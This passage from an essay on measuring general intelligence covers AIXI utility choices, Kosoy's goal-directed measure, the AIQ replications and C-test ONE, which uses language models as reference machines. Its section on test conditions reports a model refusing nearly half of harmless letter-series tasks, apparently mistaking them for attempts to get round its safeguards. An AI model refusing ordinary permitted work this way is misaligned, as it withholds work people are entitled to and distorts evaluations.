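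Wyeth and Hutter extend the AIXI agent to every continuous utility function. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if events in the distant future can change the utility only slightly. Requiring continuity excludes the environment where waiting always brings more reward, but still allows the function that makes doing nothing perfect, because an agent that stays idle for 20 steps already has a utility within a millionth of the maximum. They do not propose a new measure of intelligence. They think letting users specify the utility function could help make AI systems pursue the intended goals, so they do not look for a single universal one.

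Their work also reveals another choice. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that may stop producing output, and someone has to decide what a history that breaks off is worth. In one of their examples, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but each time has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before it pays. Rewards count for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on:

- If ending means death and no further reward, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3.
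- If it means only that the hypothesis makes no more predictions, a pessimist can assume the lowest possible reward from then on, which is 1 per step. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the order reverses.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that such endings tend to coincide with death. They say that treating these endings as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism.

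### Inferring the goal from behaviour

A tester who does not want to assign a goal can try to infer the agent's own. Yudkowsky accepts a goal only if assuming it saves more bits in predicting events than it takes to describe. He considers 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking string. If a mind wanted exactly that string, the result would count as 30 bits of optimisation. But stating the string takes about 30 bits, so assuming such a mind does not shorten the description of what happened. Now suppose a chess player wins 100 games, each of which would otherwise have been a toss-up. The hypothesis that the player wants to win and is very strong saves about 100 bits. If it takes 40 bits to state, the net saving is 60 bits. Yudkowsky also requires that there be no better explanation without a goal. For example, a coin that always lands heads can be described as doing just that, without assuming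 that it has a goal.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, has turned a similar idea into a measure of goal-directed intelligence. An agent has at least g bits of it if there is some utility function and some set of prior beliefs for which every policy that does at least as well satisfies

complexity of the policy ≥ complexity of the utility function + cost of the beliefs + g

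The bits counted for the beliefs measure how far they depart from a standard prior. An agent that does nothing fully achieves the goal of doing nothing, but its policy is no more complex than that goal, so g is about 0. A list of a million random moves also gets about 0, because the goal of making exactly those moves takes a million bits to state. If the goal of winning at chess takes 2,000 bits, ordinary beliefs add no bits, and the simplest policy that plays as well as a certain program takes 100,000 bits, then that program has a g of at least 98,000 bits. Complexity here has to include the computation a policy uses. Otherwise the simplest policy could be a short program that plays perfectly by searching every possible game to the end, and g would be tiny.

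This measure is the most direct answer to the degeneracy problem, since nobody assigns the goal and trivial goals score nothing. It still depends on a reference machine, but like Chollet's formula, it has no program lengths in an exponent. If a new machine changes each of the three other terms by at most 300 bits, g changes by at most 900 bits. That is a small change for a chess program that scores 98,000 bits, but it could reverse the order of two programs with nearly equal scores.

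Kosoy's measure also favours complex agents. The policies that do at least as well as an agent include the agent's own, so g can never exceed the complexity of that policy. A short program that learns many games could therefore rank below a long one that plays only chess. To compare how well the two learn new games, the tester must choose the games and set both programs the same goal.

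## Whether the choice changes the ranking of actual systems

The proofs that the choice of reference machine can reverse a ranking use contrived machines. To find out how often ordinary machines produce different rankings of actual systems, a tester has to generate tasks with such machines and score the systems on those tasks.

### Random programs as environments

In 2011, Legg and Veness scored agents on a test they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The agents were simple learning programs, so their scores are now of historical interest, but the test follows Υ closely.

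Legg and Veness used BF as their reference machine. BF is a programming language with only eight symbols, which move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number under it, read an input, write an output, and open or close a loop. They chose it partly because valid programs are easy to generate at random. The test draws symbols until it draws one that ends the program. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so the test gives simple environments more weight without computing K. An environment's weight comes from all the programs that produce it, whereas Υ uses only the shortest.

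In each cycle, the test puts the agent's recent actions on the input tape, runs the program, and reads an observation and a reward between −100 and 100 from the output. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. They discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 steps in any cycle. They ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that acting at random would score zero. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sampled programs.

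They sampled 10,000 programs for every agent except MC-AIXI, which needed too much computing time. With five different symbols on the tape and 100,000 cycles per program, the order from lowest to highest was:

- Random, which ignores everything it sees
- Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action but ignores observations
- Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation
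- Q(λ), which also gives earlier actions some credit for a later reward
- HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate
- MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that learns a model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures

Legg and Veness had expected this order. They repeated the test with 2, 10 and 20 symbols, with longer observations, and with the reward and the observation swapped on the tape. Learning took longer with more symbols, but Legg and Veness describe the results as qualitatively the same.

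Shortening the episodes had a clearer effect. All the scores fell, and MC-AIXI's rank changed while the other agents kept their order. Legg and Veness think MC-AIXI's complex model takes longer to learn but is the most powerful in the end. The tester's choice of episode length therefore changed the ranking of actual programs, even though the machine stayed the same.

Legg and Veness acknowledge that they have "only provided one data point" on the choice of machine. They take some hope from BF being the first and only machine they tried. This is reasonable, because if sensible rankings required a rare machine, their first choice would probably have failed. But all their variations kept BF's basic instructions, so the results are weak evidence of whether a quite different language would produce the same order. Several of the agents are also improved versions of one another, and an improvement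 that helps in nearly every environment will raise an agent's score under almost any weights. MC-AIXI, the agent whose rank changed, has a different design.

### Replications of AIQ

Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, repeated Legg and Veness's experiments with newly sampled programs. With five symbols, the agents ranked in the same order by their best scores. Most scores were within about 1.5 points of the originals. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than in the original experiments with 1,000 cycles and 4.3 points lower with 100,000, but Vadinský did not know which settings Legg and Veness had used for it.

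When Vadinský varied the number of symbols, however, the order of the agents changed, contrary to the original report. Every agent's score except Freq's fell as the number of symbols rose, and MC-AIXI's fell most. One likely reason is that extra symbols give some agents much more to learn than others. With five actions and five possible observations, a Q-learning table has 25 entries, and with 20 of each it has 400. Freq ignores observations, so the number of averages it has to learn rises only from 5 to 20. Vadinský suggests another possible reason, which is that the agents' settings were tuned too closely to the five-symbol version.

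Changing the number of symbols changes the weights and also gives the agents more actions to choose from. If tuning caused the change in order, the agents might return to their old order once retuned. Even so, his result weakens the claim that small changes to the machine do not change the ranking.

An agent's settings also greatly affected its score. Vadinský tried 840 configurations of MC-AIXI with episodes of 100,000 cycles. Those that planned only one step ahead averaged an AIQ of about 40, and those that planned further averaged about 49. The worst group of configurations averaged about 27 and the best about 52. The agents' overall results differed by less than the gap between those two groups, so a tester who chose MC-AIXI's settings carelessly could easily rank it wrongly.

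*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) concludes that AIQ seems reliable on the whole but depends on the reference machine and is sensitive to its settings. Because the agents differed so little, Vadinský suspects that the environments may not be complex enough. He had already planned to look for programs that reveal little about an agent, such as those where rewards depend only on chance or where chance overwrites the agent's action. Removing them would make the test more efficient, but the tester, and not only the machine, would then determine some of the weights.

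*Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compares Q-learning with two methods that train neural networks, VPG and PPO, using a version of the test with patched environment programs. With enough training, all three reached similar maximum scores. With little training, the differences were large: Q-learning started higher than the other two, and PPO learned faster than VPG. These results match earlier research on the methods, which Vadinský and Zeman take as a sign that the test is useful. But the ranking depends heavily on how much training the tester allows.

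### Humans against Q-learning

Also in 2011, researchers in a Spanish project called ANYNT gave people and a Q-learning program the same test. *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) describes the project's goal as a formal test, based on Kolmogorov complexity, that a wide range of subjects could take.

In the experiment Legg and Veness describe, each environment had three, six or nine states with random connections between them. One state might give a reward and another a punishment, and the reward and punishment moved between states along a fixed random path. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, a common file-compression program. The people did no better than Q-learning.

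In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) had held that such results should be judged by whether the measured difference between humans and an algorithm matches the real difference one would expect. By that standard, the tie counts against the test. His proposals for later versions included better adapting the complexity of the environments and adding social behaviour.

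Legg and Veness also attribute the result to the environments, suspecting that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. This is plausible, because an algorithm can record in a table exactly which of nine states gave rewards, while a person has to remember them and may look for a meaning that is not there. Legg and Veness add that the environments did not come from a universal machine, so the test was quite far from Υ.

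The tie may also be accurate for what the test measured. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) point out in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that relatively simple programs can pass some human IQ tests. A program can therefore match people on one kind of task without matching them on others. On this reading, the mistake was to treat success in the test's environments as general intelligence.

The dispute shows a problem with Insa Cabrera's standard. If testers reject every test that humans do not win, no test can provide independent evidence that humans are more intelligent. AIQ has a similar problem, since Legg and Veness judged it partly by whether it ranked the agents in the expected order. Testers have to rely on some clear cases, just as nobody would trust a thermometer that showed ice to be hotter than steam. But clear cases cannot settle how to rank agents about which people have no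 firm expectations, and a universal measure would be most useful for those agents.

### A language model as the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo had been working on machine-independent tests since the 1990s. In 1998 he and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test, in which the test-taker continues a series of letters. Short programs on a very small machine generated the series, and the length of the shortest program for each series determined its difficulty. They left out any series with two almost equally simple continuations. For example, a, b, b, c, c could continue with c if the rule is to repeat the nth letter n times, or with d if every letter after a appears twice.

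According to Legg and Veness, finding the shortest program required running more than 2 trillion candidates when that program was 15 symbols long. They also object that a fixed series gives an agent nothing to explore, so it cannot be a complete test of intelligence.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, presents a new version, C-test ONE, in which a language model is the reference machine. A program is a phrase, such as "the kings and queens of England", which is run by giving it to the model. The program's length in bits depends on the probability the model assigns to each word. A word with a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 adds 10 bits. Common phrases are therefore short programs, even if they contain many letters.

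The difficulty of a series also includes the work needed to run the program, measured by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes:

difficulty = cost of the phrase + log₂(number of tokens)

The difficulty is the lowest total for any phrase that makes the model continue the series correctly. The model calculates each total given the beginning of the series, so a phrase that follows naturally from the terms already shown has a low total. If the model can continue the series without help, the phrase is empty and the difficulty is zero. In practice, a search can miss the phrase with the lowest total, so the calculated difficulty is an upper bound.

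One series rotates through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. The 13 terms given to the reference model, Qwen3-14B, included only four tastes. Without a hint, the model went back to "sweet" after the fourth taste. The hint "basic tastes" did not help, but with "5 basic tastes" the model gave the missing one, umami. This hint takes 31.6 bits, and the 1,184 tokens add 10.2, so the difficulty is 41.8 bits. Twelve other models tried the series three times each without a hint, and 14 of the 36 attempts were correct. The most common mistake was to repeat "sweet".

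Hernández-Orallo generated 151 series, of which 51 passed all his checks with Qwen3-14B. The twelve models ranged from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and each had to continue every series by five terms. The rank correlation between difficulty and success rate was −0.79, where −1 would mean that a harder series always had a lower success rate. He fitted a curve to each model's results and defined the model's ability as the difficulty at which it would succeed half the time. Ten of the models also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from results on many benchmarks. For these ten, the rank correlation between ability and the index was +0.76.

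### Changing the language model

Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with two other reference machines: Qwen3-8B (a smaller model from the same family) and Phi-4-reasoning (from a different family). Changing the machine could change the difficulty of a single series considerably. Qwen3-8B needed a longer hint for the series with the tastes, which raised its difficulty from 41.8 to 74.9 bits. Phi-4-reasoning failed with every hint that did not simply list the answer, so that series was not part of its test.

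Difficulty also predicted success less well with the smaller machine, Qwen3-8B. The correlation was −0.53 for the 32 series that passed with Qwen3-8B and −0.72 for the 38 that passed with Phi-4.

But the ranking of the twelve models changed little. The rank correlation between abilities measured with Qwen3-8B and those measured with Qwen3-14B was +0.99. It was +0.92 between Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, and +0.95 between Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, much as the same length is a larger number in feet than in metres.

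Models with similar scores could still change places. Hernández-Orallo reports the difficulties at which each model's fitted curve passes through success rates of two thirds and one third. The model's ability lies halfway between them, which gives these approximate values in bits:

| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 | 239 | 152 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 151 | 221 | 153 |
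| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 102 | 148 | 94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 121 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 125 | 98 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5 by 9 bits with Qwen3-14B, but the two are nearly tied with Phi-4. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is 10 bits behind Claude Haiku 4.5 with Qwen3-14B but 20 bits ahead with Phi-4. The models' answers are the same in every column, and only the choice of series and their difficulties differ. Each column uses at most 51 series, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Still, they fit the earlier example, where the order of agents C and D depended on the machine because their scores were so close.

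A measure can also favour its own reference machine. Hernández-Orallo gave Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 the 28 series that had passed with both as reference machines. Each model's successes and failures correlated more strongly with the difficulties calculated from that model than with those calculated from the other, by 0.18 for Qwen3-14B and 0.07 for Phi-4. For the twelve other models, both sets of difficulties predicted the results about equally well. AIXI has a similar advantage on a measure built from its own prior. Hernández-Orallo therefore leaves the reference machines out of his rankings.

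This is the best evidence so far that rankings based on different ordinary machines can agree, but the three machines are similar. All are language models of modest size trained on human text, and the same Gemini model wrote the series for all of them. The result does not show that the tiny machine of the original C-test, or a language like BF, would produce the same ranking of the twelve models.

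The result also does not carry over directly to Υ, because C-test ONE does not put difficulty in an exponent. If the test weighted each series by 2 to the power of minus its difficulty, each of the easiest series, at about 8 bits, would count about 15 billion times as much as the one with the tastes. The score would then depend almost entirely on series that all the capable models can solve, and tiny differences on those would decide the ranking.

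### Human culture as a declared choice

Hernández-Orallo writes that using language models overturns the subjective choice of a universal machine because the models tie descriptions to human culture. Elsewhere he says, more cautiously, that the problem is only partially addressed. He acknowledges that his series are in English and lean towards Western culture, and notes that a tester could switch to another culture by changing the models.

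The more cautious description is better, because tying descriptions to human culture makes the choice explicit without removing it. One of the series comes from Hamlet's soliloquy, and Qwen3-14B needs only a short hint for it. A brilliant reasoner who had never read Shakespeare could fail on it for lack of schooling. Even "human culture" does not identify a single machine, since the series with the tastes gave three different results.

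Declaring the choice is still an improvement. Users can see what a score assumes, as they can with Chollet's list of human priors, and another tester can repeat the analysis with a different model. The choice also has some factual basis, since a language model's probabilities reflect what people have written. A language model is therefore suitable for comparing systems that people will use for work in their own languages, but less suitable for comparing a human with a dolphin.

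*SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, makes the opposite choice. They want a "human-agnostic" test based on general principles of compression and prediction instead of questions centred on humans. Hernández-Orallo reports that most of their sequences are binary and that they treat cultural knowledge as contamination. He also objects that they do not exclude sequences with more than one plausible continuation. Even with binary sequences, a tester must still choose how to measure the complexity of each sequence. A system that relies on what it has read would have an advantage on C-test ONE and could lose it on SuperARC, and neither result would be a mistake.

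### Choices about test conditions

How a tester runs and scores a test can change the results more than the choice between these reference machines did. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), ARC Prize reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The lower score came from the standard harness that ARC Prize uses for like-for-like comparisons. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

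Someone comparing models under equal conditions needs the 62.7% score, while someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's features may care more about the 99.9%. A rival that scored 80% on the standard harness would rank above or below Astra depending on which score the tester used for Astra.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR gave three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider the figures robust.

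The ranking on C-test ONE also depends on how refusals are counted. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer in 100 of its 213 attempts, perhaps because the strange series resembled attempts to get around its safety filters. It scored 86.1% on the attempts it answered, while GPT-5.6 Sol answered everything and scored 65.7%. If refusals and unfinished answers count as failures, Fable's score drops to about 45%. A refusal doesn't prove that the model couldn't have solved the series, but the series that Anthropic's models refused were mostly harder than the rest, so leaving them out inflates Fable's score. For his main results, Hernández-Orallo used a version in which another model answers the requests that Fable refuses. He estimates that the other model supplied about two fifths of the replies, so the score reflects the performance of both models.

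Even the rule for combining repeated attempts can change the ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 28.2% of the series in all three attempts and 35.2% in at least one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 31.0% by either rule because it gave the same answers every time. Haiku therefore ranks below Gemini for a tester who needs reliability, but above it for one who can check several answers and keep the best.

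These are choices about test conditions. In the table of agents A and B, a harness or scoring rule changes the values the agents achieve in the three environments, whereas the reference machine determines the environments' weights. Choosing a harness and deciding how much each task should count are therefore separate problems, and finding a natural reference machine would solve at most the second.

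### If scores correlate, do weights matter?

The weights matter less if systems that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Suppose model X beats model Y by 5 points on nine benchmarks and loses by 20 points on a tenth. With equal weights, X leads by 2.5 points on average. Y moves ahead only if the tenth benchmark has more than 20% of the total weight.

Even in this example, a small difference in program length can change the ranking, because Υ's weights fall exponentially with program length. If the other nine benchmarks share the remaining weight equally, the two models tie when the tenth has 2.25 times the weight of each of the others, which requires a program only about 1.2 bits shorter.

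The correlation between C-test ONE and the Epoch index is encouraging because the two have very different origins. The index combines results from benchmarks that people designed for many purposes, while C-test ONE uses newly generated series with calculated difficulties. Both rank models in broadly the same order, so changing the weight given to each would not reverse the ranking.

The correlation is less helpful for comparing models of similar ability. With ten models, a rank correlation of 0.76 means that a model's two ranks typically differ by about two places. The ordinary correlation between the scores is 0.87, but with so few models its 95% interval runs from 0.53 to 0.97. On a graph of ability against the index, individual models lie up to 26 bits from the line of best fit. The six strongest models are within about 27 bits of one another, so deviations of that size could change their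 order.

Benchmarks can also agree because they test similar things. Pereyda (2025) observes that most benchmarks either focus on one type of domain or combine several without considering how similar or complex they are. If eight of ten benchmarks involve programming, strong agreement among those eight is little evidence of how well a model would do at nursing or diplomacy. Pereyda proposes measuring the similarity and complexity of domains, which would show how much independent evidence a set of benchmarks provides. This proposal is also called AIQ, but it is different from Legg and Veness's test of the same name.

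The systems resemble one another too. All ten are language models, and a larger network or more training tends to improve many of their abilities at once. Deep Blue's rank, by contrast, would depend almost entirely on the weight given to chess. The ANYNT experiment compared people with a Q-learning table, which can match them in an environment of nine states but cannot hold a conversation. A correlation among language models gives no reason to think the weights are unimportant for agents as different as these.
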